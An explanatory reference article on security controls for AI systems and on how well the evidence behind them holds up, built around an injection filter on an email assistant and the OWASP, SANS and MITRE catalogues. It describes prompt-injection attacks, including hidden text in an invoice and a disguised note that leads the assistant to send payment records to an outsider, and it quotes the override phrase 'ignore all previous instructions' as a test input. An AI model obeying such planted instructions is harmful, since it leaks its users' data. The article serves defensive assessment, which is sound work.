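# Security controls for AI systems: which are validated and which are untested recommendations

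## What is a security control for an AI system, and what does it mean to say that it works?

A security control is a technical or organisational measure meant to prevent, limit, detect or recover from an attack. Passwords, firewalls and backups are controls, and so are staff training and a rule that two people sign off every large payment. AI systems need all of these because they are computer systems, but they also contain assets that older software lacked. *General controls*, part of an AI security guide from the software security non-profit OWASP, lists training data, model parameters and the background instructions that a system adds to each request. It recommends controls ranging from an inventory of AI projects to honeypots, which are fake servers or data stores that lure intruders into revealing themselves. Standards bodies, governments, researchers and vendors have recommended hundreds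 of measures.

*Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Federal Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53A, 2014 edition), a manual from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines controls as safeguards or countermeasures "designed to protect" the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. Under this definition, a measure is a control because of its purpose, even if every attacker gets past it. People have tried hard to defeat some controls for AI systems, but many others have never been tested, so an organisation that has a control still needs evidence that it works.

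### An email assistant and its attackers

Suppose a company gives an employee in its accounts department an AI assistant for email. The assistant runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce language. It reads incoming mail, opens attachments, drafts replies and can send messages. Three controls protect it:

- An injection filter scans each incoming email and quarantines any that seems to contain instructions aimed at the assistant.
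- A sandbox, which is an isolated computing environment that limits what a program or AI agent can reach, cuts the assistant off from every other machine except the mail server.
- A company rule requires the employee to approve each outgoing message before it leaves.

The filter is meant to stop prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI system reads so that it acts against its user. A language model receives the employee's request and the email as a single stretch of text, and it cannot reliably tell which instructions the employee authorized. An outsider can add a line of white text on a white background to an invoice, telling the assistant to forward last month's payment records to an outside address. If the assistant complies, the outsider has used the employee's access without logging in. Engineers call this kind of filter a guardrail, meaning that it is separate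 from the model and screens what goes into or comes out of it.

In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user is the attacker and enters an input that gets the model to produce what its developer meant it to refuse. If the employee coaxes the assistant into writing a fraudulent letter to a customer, the injection filter offers no protection because the request doesn't arrive as incoming mail.

A claim that the filter works has to specify the attacker. A threat model states who the attacker is, what they want, what they know and what they can do. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), uses similar elements, which the OECD's summary lists as the attacker's goals, capabilities and access, and knowledge of how the model learns. For the email assistant, the threat model might describe an outsider who wants the payment records, can send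 the employee any number of emails, knows which filter the company bought and cannot log in to anything. These details matter because a filter that stops a stranger may fail against someone who has bought a copy and can practise on it.

Testers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked cases, in which the attacker reaches the goal. The two shares can differ widely. Suppose testers write 100 malicious emails and send each one ten times, and 30 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. The rate per attempt is 3 per cent, but if the successes fall on 30 different emails, the rate per case is 30 per cent. The rate also depends on which goal is measured, because an email that gets past the filter may still produce a draft that the employee refuses to send. And a low rate per attempt can mean weak protection if the attacker can try many times. If each email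 independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who sends 100 of them succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent.

### Three claims about one control

A vendor or security officer who says that a filter works may mean that the company has installed it, that it runs as specified, or that it stops the attacks it is meant to stop. People often confuse these claims, but evidence for one gives little support to the others. An implementation check tests whether a control is installed and runs as specified. Validation is evidence that, under a stated threat model, the control makes the attacks it is meant for less successful or less harmful.

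An administrator can confirm in a few minutes that the email filter is installed by checking in the mail settings that every incoming message passes through it. A tester then checks whether it runs as specified. Suppose the specification requires the filter to give each email a score between 0 and 1 for the likelihood that it contains an injection, and to quarantine every email that scores above 0.9. The tester sends 200 emails containing well-known injection phrases, such as "ignore all previous instructions". All 200 score above 0.9, and the filter quarantines and logs each one.

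Then an attacker sends an email that contains none of those phrases. It looks like a routine note about the annual reconciliation, and it mentions that whoever handles this mailbox sends the payment records to the auditor at the address below. The filter scores it at 0.2 and lets it through, as the specification requires, and the assistant treats the note as part of its work. No component has malfunctioned. The specification covers only scores, so meeting it protects the payment records only if dangerous emails get high scores. The tester's 200 emails checked that assumption only for phrases the filter's makers already knew. An adaptive test, in which the attacker changes the attack to suit the control, would have tested that assumption more rigorously.

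The other two controls can fail in the same way. The sandbox may block every connection except the one to the mail server, as designed, while the stolen records leave by email. Every message may have a logged approval, as the approval rule requires, even though the employee approves the fortieth draft of the day without reading it.

A test that uses a real attack can also mislead, because it is easy to read a pass against one threat model as a pass against all of them. SC Media, a trade publication for security professionals, gives an example that appears to be an illustration rather than a documented incident. An AI agent that answers questions from a company's internal documents gives classified files to unauthorized users. Prompt-injection tests had confirmed that the model would not execute malicious code or leak credentials, but nobody had tested whether the retrieval system, which fetches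 documents for the model, followed each user's permissions.

### What a conventional assessment establishes

Computer security has long distinguished between the three claims. NIST's glossary defines a *security control assessment* as an evaluation of how far controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". The desired outcome is tied to meeting the system's security requirements, so much depends on how those requirements are written. The requirement "no outsider obtains payment records through the assistant" concerns attacks, but a company can meet the requirement "the mail system has an injection filter" just by installing one.

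SP 800-53A turns the definition into assessment procedures. NIST (2022) issued the current revision in January 2022 and patched it in November 2023. Assessors can use three methods, which support different claims.

To examine is to check, inspect or study (NIST glossary, *examine*) things such as policies, design documents, configuration settings and logs. For the email assistant, the configuration settings would show that the filter is installed, and a log of quarantined messages would give some evidence that it has been running. The assessor cannot use either to find attacks that the filter let through, because a filter does not log what it fails to recognise.

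In an interview, the assessor might ask the employee how they decide whether to approve a draft. The answer can show that the employee knows the rule, and it may reveal a gap between the written procedure and daily practice, but it is weak evidence that the employee would spot a malicious draft.

The remaining method is the test, which NIST's glossary entry *Test* defines as exercising the object under specified conditions "to compare actual with expected behavior". What a test can show depends on the expected behaviour and the conditions. If the expected behaviour is "quarantines emails that score above 0.9", a pass shows that the filter runs as specified. A pass is evidence that the filter stops attacks only if the expected behaviour is that the records stay inside the company and the conditions include a capable person trying to get them out.

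Published procedures mostly take the narrower view. Ross and Pillitteri (2024), in *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information*, adapt SP 800-53A for organisations outside the US government that hold sensitive federal information. Their procedure for malicious code has the assessor determine whether scanners are in place at the system's entry and exit points, whether the organisation updates them, and whether they are set to scan files from outside and block or quarantine what they detect. It does not require measuring what share of malicious files the scanners catch. NIST's control for spam, the ordinary control most similar to an injection filter, also specifies no detection rate. The text in The Aerospace Corporation's *SI 8* requires an organisation to use spam protection that detects and acts on unsolicited messages, and to keep it updated. Ross and Pillitteri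 say their evidence supports a claim of "compliance", and they set no expectation about how many methods an assessor uses, so a finding can rest largely on documents and conversations.

Conventional assessment does consider attackers to some extent. Some of the statements that Ross and Pillitteri have assessors check describe outcomes, such as that the system prevents unauthorised transfer of information through shared resources, although the procedure does not specify who should attempt the transfer or how hard they should try. NIST's wider catalogue of controls also includes penetration testing, in which skilled testers imitate adversaries. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8* page explains that such a test can gauge a system's resistance within set limits of time, resources and skills. The result is evidence about whether the system stops attackers who work within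 similar limits.

The narrow procedures also rely on testing done by others. Ross and Pillitteri point out that independent organisations typically test commercial security products, and can do so in greater depth because the same product then goes into hundreds of thousands of systems. An assessor who finds such a product properly installed can rely on those tests. A new injection filter may not have been tested this way, in which case the same compliance audit establishes less than it appears to.

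### Why AI makes the last claim harder to establish

Some controls around an AI system are ordinary software, such as a sandbox's network rules, which an assessor can read line by line. The model itself, and any filters that are also models, are harder to assess.

AI systems learn their behaviour from data, which makes it hard to check by inspection. An engineer who writes a rule against attachments ending in ".exe" can read the rule and know what it blocks. A learned email filter has no such rule to read, because its developers supplied examples of malicious and harmless emails and training adjusted the filter's many numerical parameters until it sorted the examples well. OWASP lists incomprehensible processing among the particularities of AI, along with the fact that models generalise from data, so that being wrong is part of normal operation. An assessor therefore has to test the filter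 on a sample of attacks. If it stops all 300 attacks drawn at random from some pool, a statistician can say with 95 per cent confidence that it misses fewer than about 1 per cent of the attacks in that pool. This estimate does not apply to attacks from outside the pool, which an attacker is free to write and has good reason to try.

The inputs are also open-ended. A web form that expects a date can reject everything else, but an email assistant has to accept ordinary language. A malicious sentence of twenty words, with three interchangeable choices for each word, has 3^20 versions, or about 3.5 billion, and the attacker can also switch languages or split the instruction across two emails. The filter can't block everything that resembles an instruction, because business mail is full of them ("please forward this to Anna", "please pay by Friday"). A stricter threshold catches more attacks but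 quarantines more genuine mail, so a claim about how many attacks a filter stops means little without the number of harmless emails it stops.

Finally, the system keeps changing. Developers replace models often, and a company that rents its model from a provider may find a new version behind the same assistant. After an ordinary software update, engineers can read which lines changed and retest the parts they affect, but retraining changes numbers throughout a model, and no list of changes shows which emails will now get a different response. Even an unchanged model can become less reliable, as OWASP notes, when its inputs drift away from its training data. A test result from March describes the combination of model, filter and tools in use that month, and a new test is needed to find out how far it applies to the combination in use by autumn.

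A control's maturity is how fully vendors have developed it and how widely organisations have adopted it. Validation is the evidence that the control reduces successful attacks or their harm, and it should be graded separately. An injection filter could come with every major email product before anyone had seriously tried to defeat it, and a laboratory prototype with no users could have strong test results.

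## Where do the recommended controls come from, and what evidence stood behind them?

A company that buys an injection filter has often read that it should have one, and may well assume that someone tested the measure before recommending it. *Cyber Security for AI Recommendations* (Garraghan, 2024) aimed to identify every type of measure proposed for protecting AI from attack and, where possible, to determine how well each one works in practice. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology commissioned the review from Mindgard, an AI security company.

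### The review for the UK government

Garraghan searched for English-language material published between 1 January 2020 and 12 January 2024, and included a few older papers that had introduced or popularised a technique. He used search engines with keywords such as "adversarial ML" and "AI security", looked through company and government websites, and followed citations. His final set had 67 publications: 30 academic papers, 18 government documents, 14 documents from technology companies, four from cross-sector initiatives, and one news article or blog post. He left out documents from standards bodies because many were still under debate and most were behind paywalls.

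Thousands of academic papers covered his subject, so he favoured those that reported experiments, studied systems in real use, or were, in his expert judgment, influential and effective. Another reviewer might have chosen differently, but these criteria favoured measures with evidence behind them, so his selection is unlikely to explain a shortage of evidence among the measures he picked.

From the 67 publications he drew 45 recommendations, of which 27 are technical, such as encrypting model files or capping the number of queries a user can send. The other 18 are general, such as training staff. A technical recommendation could qualify on any of three bases:

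- **Documented in production.** It comes from a specific, documented case involving an AI system in real use.
- **Shown in a laboratory.** Researchers have demonstrated in an experiment that it is feasible.
- **Hypothesised.** Researchers or practitioners think that it might work.

The general recommendations come from conceptual frameworks, which typically rest on the expertise and experience of the people who wrote them.

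These bases differ widely in strength, but the review puts all 45 measures in one list. Each entry names the publications that recommend the measure and, for most technical measures, the attacks it should counter, but doesn't state the basis for the recommendation. Garraghan also defines a recommendation as something that "reduces the cyber security risk" to AI, so even a measure that someone only hypothesised counts as reducing risk, which is the effect the review was trying to establish.

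To see how the measures had worked in practice, he gathered reports of attacks on AI systems in production. He found 23, and fewer than 30 per cent, so six at most, were actual security incidents. The others were demonstrations by researchers and testers. Two of the incidents were large frauds. In China, attackers bought high-definition photographs of faces on an online black market, turned them into video with a virtual camera app, and got past the face recognition in a local government tax system. They then sent invoices from shell companies and took $77 million. In California, a fraudster filed 180 false unemployment claims with forged driving licences that an automated identity check accepted, and withdrew at least $3.4 million. Cases like these show that a control failed, but not which other control would have stopped the fraud.

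Only two of the reported cases include evidence on whether a remedy worked in a production system. One involved checking software dependencies (the outside components a program relies on) in PyTorch, a library for building models. The other involved detecting inputs crafted to fool a neural network that recognises malware. In the remaining cases, the people who reported the attack either suggested a remedy, sometimes inferred from academic papers, or offered none.

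According to Garraghan, 7 per cent of the reports had examined how effective different remedies were, 26 per cent had inferred a remedy from similar models in the academic literature, 27 per cent had offered one without supporting evidence and 40 per cent had offered none. These shares are best treated as approximate, because they do not fit a total of 23 and he states no other base. A total of 30 would come close, with two, eight, eight and twelve reports. He adds that an organisation that published no remedy had very likely fixed the problem without saying so.

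He concludes that many of the technical recommendations in the major frameworks rest on inference from academic work. An experiment on one image classifier in a university laboratory may support a measure, but readers of a framework will apply that measure to quite different systems.

The review also gives reason not to trust a measure just because many authorities recommend it. Garraghan found considerable overlap between the recommendations of OWASP, NIST, Google, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI. In several instances, these frameworks cited each other. He suggests that their authors collaborate, that many of the frameworks exist to collect good practice, and that little detailed information is available about what has worked in production. The review lists eleven publications for "model hardening", which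 means making a model more robust to adversarial inputs, but those eleven endorsements may trace back to one or two experiments. Garraghan also cites one statement second-hand, attributing it to NIST but giving OWASP as the reference.

Some advice did not match the attack. In model extraction, an attacker sends a model many queries and trains a copy on the answers. For this threat, OWASP and MITRE referred readers to general controls, including at least 16 measures on governance and on limiting data. Garraghan objects that encrypting data or tokenising it (replacing sensitive values with stand-ins) cannot help when the model must give users meaningful answers, because the attacker trains the copy on those answers.

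He has a commercial interest in the subject. He was chief executive of Mindgard as well as a professor at Lancaster University, and he predicts in the review that organisations will buy more AI security products. A company in that market may benefit from a finding that existing advice lacks evidence. However, he also argues that much of the advice is conventional security practice which organisations already follow, and that the new problems can be overcome. Anyone can also check the overlap between frameworks by following their references.

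The review is now out of date. Its 45 recommendations include jailbreak detection and content filters, but none specifically for AI agents, which act through software tools. By August 2026, OWASP AI Exchange's *Input threats*, the section of OWASP's guide on malicious inputs, contained detailed advice on agents. One example is the "Agentic Rule of Two", under which an agent should do no more than two of three things in a session: process untrusted input, access private data or sensitive systems, and change something or communicate with the outside. If it needs all three, a human should supervise it. The email assistant in the accounts department does all three, so under this rule it would be essential that an employee approve each message, as the company requires.

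### How model distillation stayed on the lists

The first technical recommendation in Garraghan's review is model distillation, in which developers train a "student" model to imitate a "teacher". Suppose the teacher assigns a photograph of a stop sign a 90 per cent probability of being "stop", 8 per cent "give way" and 2 per cent "speed limit". Distillation trains the student on all three probabilities, whereas ordinary training uses only the correct label. The hope was that this would smooth the student's boundaries between categories, making it harder for an attacker to get a stop sign classified as a speed limit sign by altering a few pixels.

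In 2016, Papernot and colleagues proposed distillation as a defence at a leading security conference. That same year, Carlini and Wagner published a reply, *Defensive distillation is not robust to adversarial examples*. Nearly eight years later, Garraghan could still cite publications from OWASP, NIST and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security as sources for the recommendation. He mentions the contrary evidence at the end of his entry, but under model hardening he again lists distillation as a way to make models robust, citing MITRE and giving no warning.

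The technique was still on OWASP's list in August 2026, under the name "adversarial-robust distillation". OWASP AI Exchange describes it much as Garraghan does, advises care because "security concerns have arisen" about its effectiveness, and cites both papers from 2016, where readers can follow the dispute.

The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, has aligned its *Critical AI Security Guidelines, v1.3* (Abugharbia, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) with OWASP's guide. The guidelines recommend adversarial robust distillation without a caveat, although the only source they cite for it is OWASP's page, which warns about a technique of that name. They describe it differently from OWASP, as a way to transfer robustness from larger models to smaller ones. This may be a separate technique, in which the teacher model already resists attacks. If so, OWASP's page does not describe the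 technique that the guidelines recommend, and its warning is about a different one.

So the defence was still being passed on nearly a decade later, even though researchers had disputed it within a year. A new paper is enough to get a measure onto a list, and the measure stays there even after it is refuted unless an editor removes it. Anyone who copies the list in the meantime may copy the recommendation without the warning.

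### What current catalogues cite

Distillation could be an unlucky example, so it helps to follow other controls from the catalogue to the evidence.

*Rate limiting* restricts how often a user can query a model. OWASP AI Exchange calls it a primary control against many input threats and supports this claim with a calculation. At one interaction per minute, an attack that needs 10,000 interactions takes about 167 hours, or seven days, which gives defenders time to notice. Its references are an article on two ways of programming a rate limit and an OWASP guide to preventing denial of service, in which attackers overload a system. These can help an engineer build the control, but neither tests how many attacks on AI it stops.

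The argument for rate limiting is sound for slow attacks, but it does not apply to every threat model. According to OWASP, fooling a model without knowledge of its internals typically takes thousands of queries, whereas an adversarial patch, a small image that an attacker adds to a scene to mislead the model, takes only tens. At one query per minute, 50 queries take less than an hour. An attacker who practises on a similar model needs no queries to the target, and one with ten accounts could finish the seven-day attack in about 17 hours. Rate limiting also does not stop a prompt injection that works on the first attempt. Abugharbia and colleagues advise readers to consider rate limiting and refer them to OWASP, but they reproduce neither the calculation nor the exceptions.

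*Input distortion* has a much larger literature. The defender blurs, compresses or adds noise to each input to try to break attacks that depend on precise details. OWASP states that such defences are "effective against both evasion attacks and data poisoning attacks" (evasion fools a model with a crafted input, and poisoning corrupts its training data), but acknowledges a few sentences later that attackers have ways around them.

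Four of the eight references propose defences of this kind, including one on compressing images and one on applying many random changes. The list also includes *Ensembles of weak defenses are not strong*, by He and colleagues, and *Obfuscated gradients give a false sense of security*, by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, which both criticise such defences. OWASP prints all eight as a plain list and doesn't indicate which defences the critical papers defeated. Here the catalogue does cite experiments, but the reader has to work out what they show overall. The SANS guidelines cover the subject with one sentence, which advises adding noise to inputs, and a link to OWASP.

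*Limiting technical details* means withholding information that attackers could use to tailor their attacks to a system. OWASP supports this control by citing an entry in MITRE's ATLAS on attackers who acquire public AI models and data, and a control in the international standard ISO 27002 on keeping an inventory of assets. The ATLAS entry describes the threat, and the ISO control is another recommendation. OWASP's comment that the ISO control "covers this control fully" refers to the standard's coverage of the subject.

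There is some evidence for the concern. Garraghan found that over 40 per cent of published attacks on AI had used publicly available model information or data endpoints. But he did not establish how many of those attacks would have failed without them, and he declined to recommend secrecy as the solution.

Citations to standards may soon become even weaker evidence of independent support. In October 2025 OWASP reported that it had contributed a substantial part of two standards then in development, the international ISO/IEC 27090 and the European prEN 18282. Rob van der Veer, who founded the AI Exchange, co-edits the European standard and is a contributing author of the SANS guidelines. In seven of the eight categories in those guidelines, every listed reference leads to the AI Exchange. It is normal for specialists to work on several documents, and this helps keep their advice consistent.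 But a security officer who finds the same control in OWASP's guide, the SANS guidelines and a European standard should not count them as three independent judgements.

OWASP and SANS are closely connected, so other catalogues may not share their practices. The Cloud Security Alliance has an AI Controls Matrix, NIST has been preparing control overlays that adapt its general catalogue to AI, and the European standards body ETSI has a baseline standard. Readers can judge a control in any of them the same way, by following its references until they reach a test or run out.

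### Hundreds of measures

In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) extracted 831 recommended measures from 13 widely discussed documents published between 2023 and 2025. The documents covered AI risk in general, so the total includes measures such as whistleblower protection and environmental reporting. The researchers classified 101 measures (12 per cent) as technical and security controls, of which 32 concern the security of models and infrastructure. They classified more measures, 127, as testing and auditing.

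The figure of 831 is a fair indication of how much advice an organisation faces, but it is not a complete count of distinct controls. The counts for the 13 documents add up to exactly that number, which suggests that a measure found in two documents is counted twice. The researchers selected the documents by hand, without a systematic search. Two government publications, NIST's profile for generative AI and a UK paper on frontier AI, supply 373 of the entries, or 45 per cent.

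Saeri and colleagues state that they did not evaluate whether the measures work, what they cost or how they affect one another. Like Garraghan, they define a mitigation as an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk, so they had to assume that effect when deciding what to include. They also found that many measures are listed without the risk they address. Four of the 13 documents contain no link, explicit or implied, between measures and risks. Without that link, a tester has no threat model to validate a measure against.

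### The case for the catalogues

In fairness, the people who compile these lists never promised a ranking. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* offers practical advice and references, and claims to represent "the consensus on AI security and privacy". A consensus among practitioners is useful to a company that has to secure an AI assistant now and cannot wait for years of experiments. A broad list may also remind the company of a threat it had overlooked. Many entries are ordinary security measures, such as access control, that were not developed specifically for AI.

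OWASP also acknowledges uncertainty about some controls. It says that the risk reduction from hiding a model's confidence scores from users should be validated by testing "rather than assumed", and that only a representative test can show whether detecting unusual inputs is worthwhile. It warns that a defence against prompt injection may pass a test with fixed example attacks and still fail against an attacker who adapts. It therefore advises readers to expect some injections to succeed and to limit the damage by restricting what the model can do. Abugharbia and colleagues also warn that guardrails can fail, and tell organisations not to give a model access to any information it must never disclose.

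This answers the charge that the catalogues oversell their contents, at least for readers who get as far as the limitations. But it leaves the testing to those readers, most of whom have less expertise than the people who wrote the list. A full entry in OWASP's guide has headings for the control's objective, when it applies, how to implement it, how it reduces risk, its limitations and its references, but none for the hardest test anyone has run on the control or the result of that test.

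## How can the evidence behind a control be graded?

A catalogue could list the hardest test anyone has run on each control, but its editors would first need a way to compare a vendor's demonstration with a university experiment or a year of incident records. Garraghan's three bases (production, laboratory and hypothesis) are a start. Other researchers and organisations have built their own grading schemes, but these grade different things, and readers can easily assume that a high grade given to an attack, a paper or an organisation also applies to a control.

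### What the existing schemes grade

MITRE grades the attacks in ATLAS with a label called technique maturity, which it added in September 2025. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines the label as "the level of evidence behind the technique's use". A technique is *feasible* if researchers have shown that it works in an academic setting. It is *demonstrated* if it has worked on a realistic AI system or in a red-team exercise, in which testers play the attacker, and *realized* if a real attacker has used it in an incident. In MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), acquiring public models and datasets is a realized technique, while searching journals for details of a target's AI is only feasible. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that users can now filter attacks by this label to help them prioritise between emerging and mature threats.

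The label helps a defender decide which attacks to worry about first, but not which mitigation to choose. ATLAS also lists mitigations and links them to techniques, but the definition concerns attacks, and MITRE describes no counterpart for mitigations in either announcement. If mitigations have no label of their own, a reader who sees one beside a realized technique may wrongly infer that it is as well established as the threat, even if nobody has tested it.

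A risk calculation can rely on the same inference. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) uses ATLAS's links between attack techniques and mitigations to calculate how feasible each attack is against a particular system. An attack gets the lowest feasibility only if all its core mitigations are strong. The paper notes that ATLAS's mitigations are abstract, so someone has to specify what evidence to inspect for each. But a link records only that a mitigation is associated with a technique, so the calculated feasibility is no more reliable than the assumption that the mitigation works.

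ATLAS's case studies contain some evidence about controls. In a 2025 incident, researchers at the security company ReversingLabs found malware in models that Picklescan had not flagged. Picklescan is a program that the model-sharing site Hugging Face uses to scan models for malicious code. It needed to load a file completely, and someone had apparently corrupted these files so that the malware ran before loading failed. This would be useful to anyone choosing a model scanner, but MITRE files it as an incident, under the attack. Tests of mitigations also appear in separate papers. *Automating Generative AI Guidelines* (Wilson, 2025) proposes automated tests that developers can run while building a system to see how well one ATLAS mitigation protects against prompt injection.

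Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Clawed and Dangerous*, grade papers. They collected 50, of which 45 deal directly with the security of AI agents and five with older engineering such as browser isolation. They sorted the evidence into six types:

- surveys of existing work
- benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks
- prototypes with experiments
- empirical studies, such as audits and red-team exercises
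- deployment experience
- formal models, which are mathematical analyses with explicit guarantees

Chen and colleagues also put each paper in one of three tiers by how it was published. Ten papers were peer-reviewed, which they treat as the strongest evidence. Three came from laboratories' own publications. The other 37 were preprints, which authors post without waiting for peer review, and Chen and colleagues treat these as provisional.

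Only one of the 50 papers, a retrospective on defending Google's Gemini, reports deployment experience. Twelve papers propose defences, and three are audits. The ten benchmarks mostly measure whether attacks succeed. None measures how long a system takes to recover after an attack, or tests whether an operator can withdraw an agent's permissions in time. The collection therefore has no standard test for controls meant to limit damage.

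The tiers are a weak guide to whether a defence works, because peer reviewers do not normally attack the control a paper describes. Defensive distillation, for example, would have gone into the top tier as a conference paper. A preprint may report a very demanding test. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that one analyst coded all the papers, so they could not measure whether a second would have sorted them the same way.

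Maturity models usually grade organisations, and each level lists the practices an organisation must have adopted to reach it. SANS has published one for AI security. Another, AI-ZTMM, extends to AI agents the principle of zero trust, under which no user, device or program gets access without a check, even inside the company's own network. Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026) reviewed both in *AgentStripes* while designing their own model, and classified them under "control posture", roughly the set of controls an organisation has in place. The SANS model caps an organisation's score according to its evidence, but has no peer-reviewed validation. AI-ZTMM is a four-level self-assessment that experts have reviewed but no organisation has yet applied.

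Models like these measure adoption. The company with the email assistant could reach a high level by installing the filter on every mailbox, naming someone responsible for it and reviewing the policy each quarter, even though the note about the annual reconciliation would still get through to the assistant. Capping the score by evidence would not help if the evidence only shows that the filter is installed. Adoption is still worth measuring, because the filter can't protect a mailbox it isn't installed on, and a careful assessment may find mailboxes the company missed.

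### Recording the evidence separately

Naik and colleagues rate a single released version of an agent instead of an organisation. Their model covers 40 capabilities, such as a limit on how long the agent can run and approval for actions with real-world effects. An assessor rates each from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong), and separately records how anyone knows:

- E0: the assessor could not assess it.
- E1: documentation describes it.
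- E2: it is visible in the code or configuration.
- E3: the developer has shown it in actual runs.
- E4: it passes a published set of tests that anyone can re-run.
- E5a: the assessor has tested it.
- E5b: a third party, independent of both developer and assessor, has tested it.

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, is a precedent for grading evidence. Its seven assurance levels indicate how rigorously a product was evaluated, regardless of its claimed security functions.

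The model then combines the two judgements in a score. Each evidence level has a credit *e* between 0 and 1, and a capability with rating *r* contributes (*r*/3) × *e*. A strong safeguard known only from documentation scores 3/3 × 0.50 = 0.50, while an adequate safeguard that the assessor can see in the code scores 2/3 × 0.70, or about 0.47. A safeguard that is only documented can therefore outscore one that is visible in the code. Naik and colleagues recognise this problem and report the ratings and the evidence beside the score. They also allow no agent above the second of seven levels, which they call stripes, until someone has shown its main safety behaviours in actual runs.

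For prompt injection, the runs must include at least 20 attacks from a published collection, withheld from the developer and repeated at least five times each. The agent passes if no injected instruction triggers a consequential action. Independent testers can meet this minimum without designing any attacks for that agent, so the highest evidence level allows a static test. The minimum sample is also small. Even if the 20 attacks were drawn at random from a pool and all failed, up to about 14 per cent of the pool could still succeed, at 95 per cent confidence.

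Naik and colleagues tried the model on 30 public agents, using only their code and documentation. Three language-model judges assessed each capability from a selection of the agent's files. Because the judges had no evidence from runs, no agent could get more than two stripes. Seventeen got one stripe and one got two. The other 12 received no definite level because the judges had not seen the files they needed.

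Naik and colleagues then repeated the assessment. When the judges saw the same evidence again, 27 of 30 levels stayed the same, but when the selection of evidence changed, only 11 of 22 did. Human assessors might be steadier, but they too read a selection of a company's documents, so a grade is hard to check unless the assessor lists the evidence used. Judges can also agree with each other and still be wrong. The researchers revised their rules after seeing the first results and have not yet validated the levels.

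*Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (2026), by Chung and Badhe of Google, presents a method for auditing AI features built into the operating systems of phones and computers. The method records a control's maturity, the strength of the evidence, the outcome of any test and the status of the claim separately. The lowest grade of evidence (E1) is a company's stated policy, and the second (E2) is a design or configuration that an assessor can inspect. The third (E3) is a record of the feature actually running, or a completed evaluation of limited scope. The top grade (E4) requires a validation package that includes attempts to make the control fail, a statement of what the tests covered and how uncertain the results are, and a repeat of the tests after the system changes.

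The entries are not fully independent, as Chung and Badhe point out, because a control needs E4 evidence to get the highest maturity rating. Their method still handles gaps usefully, since an assessor who finds no evidence marks the control as undetermined and gives a zero only on positive evidence that the control is missing or contradicted. They applied the method to four features from Apple, Google and Microsoft, using public documents and running no tests. All four reached level 1 of 3 on limiting access to data, while a category that includes notice to users stayed undetermined. These ratings describe what the companies' documents support, and finding out how well the features protect people would still require testing them.

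### Five evidence grades

The five evidence grades below are this reference's own synthesis, meant to record what happened when people attacked a given control, which none of the schemes above does. No standards body has adopted the grades, and nobody has measured whether two assessors would apply them the same way.

| Grade | What stands behind the control | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Asserted | A recommendation with no cited test or worked-out argument | A guideline that tells companies to filter email for injections and gives no reason |
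| Argued | Reasoning, or results for a similar control in ordinary software | OWASP's calculation of how much a rate limit slows an attack |
| Author-tested | Tests only by those who propose, build or sell the control | Experiments by the researchers who proposed distillation |
| Independently tested | Tests by people with no stake in the control | Carlini and Wagner's attack on distillation |
| Field-tested | Measurements of what happened in real use, such as incidents prevented or losses reduced | A comparison of fraud losses with and without a second approval for payments |

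A grade describes the best kind of evidence available, whatever the result. Distillation rose from author-tested to independently tested in 2016 because outsiders attacked it and reported that it failed. People therefore know a good deal about a control with a high grade, but the control may not work.

The result needs its own entry, which should give the attack success rate, per attempt or per case, and how much harmless activity the control blocked. Another entry should record whether the test was static, with a fixed set of attacks, or adaptive.

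The record should also state the threat model. Chung and Badhe distinguish seven classes of attacker by their access, from someone who plants instructions in a web page to malicious software already on the device, and they do not apply a result for one class to a stronger one. The record should include the system version and the date so that readers can judge how far the result still applies. Naik and colleagues treat a level as expired when the developer releases a new version of the agent, and they reassess any result older than twelve months before using it again. The record should also list the documents used as evidence, because Naik and colleagues found that evidence can change.

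### A record for the email filter

Suppose the vendor of the email filter has published one test, and the company's security officer writes it up. All the figures are invented.

| Entry | Injection filter |
|---|---|
| Evidence grade | Author-tested |
| Evidence examined | The vendor's test report; a search for outside tests found none |
| Result | 40 of 1,000 malicious emails got past the filter (4 per cent per attempt); it also quarantined 100 of 5,000 harmless emails (2 per cent) |
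| Static or adaptive | Static: the emails came from a public collection that predates the filter |
| Threat model | An outsider who sends each email once and knows nothing about the filter |
| System version | Filter version 3.1, threshold 0.9, tested without an assistant behind it |
| Date | March 2026 |

The officer's earlier check with 200 well-known injection phrases is not in the record, because it was an implementation check. The vendor's test is stronger evidence, but it used a weaker attacker than the one the company fears, who knows which filter the company bought and can send any number of emails. Nobody has tested the filter against that stronger attacker, so the 4 per cent is not an estimate of the company's risk, and the filter's grade against that attacker is at best "argued". The vendor also counted only the emails that got past the filter and did not measure whether payment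 records were leaked.

Suppose that in June a university team with no stake in the filter buys a copy. The team rewrites each of 50 malicious emails until it gets through or reaches 100 attempts, and 45 get through. The officer adds a second record: independently tested, adaptive, 90 per cent per case. The March record stays because it still describes how the filter performs against an attacker who doesn't adapt. The new test raises the filter's grade but gives the company less reason to rely on the filter. If the vendor retrains the filter in August and releases version 4.0, both records will describe a product that the company no longer runs.

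### Independence, realism and proof

One objection is that a single ladder mixes two qualities. The step from author-tested to independently tested depends on who did the measuring, while the step up to field-tested depends on where they did it. Suppose the vendor compares its customers' fraud losses before and after they installed the filter, and announces a fall of 60 per cent. As field evidence, this would rank above the university team's test, even though the vendor has a stake in the answer and losses may have fallen for another reason, such as the arrest of a gang.

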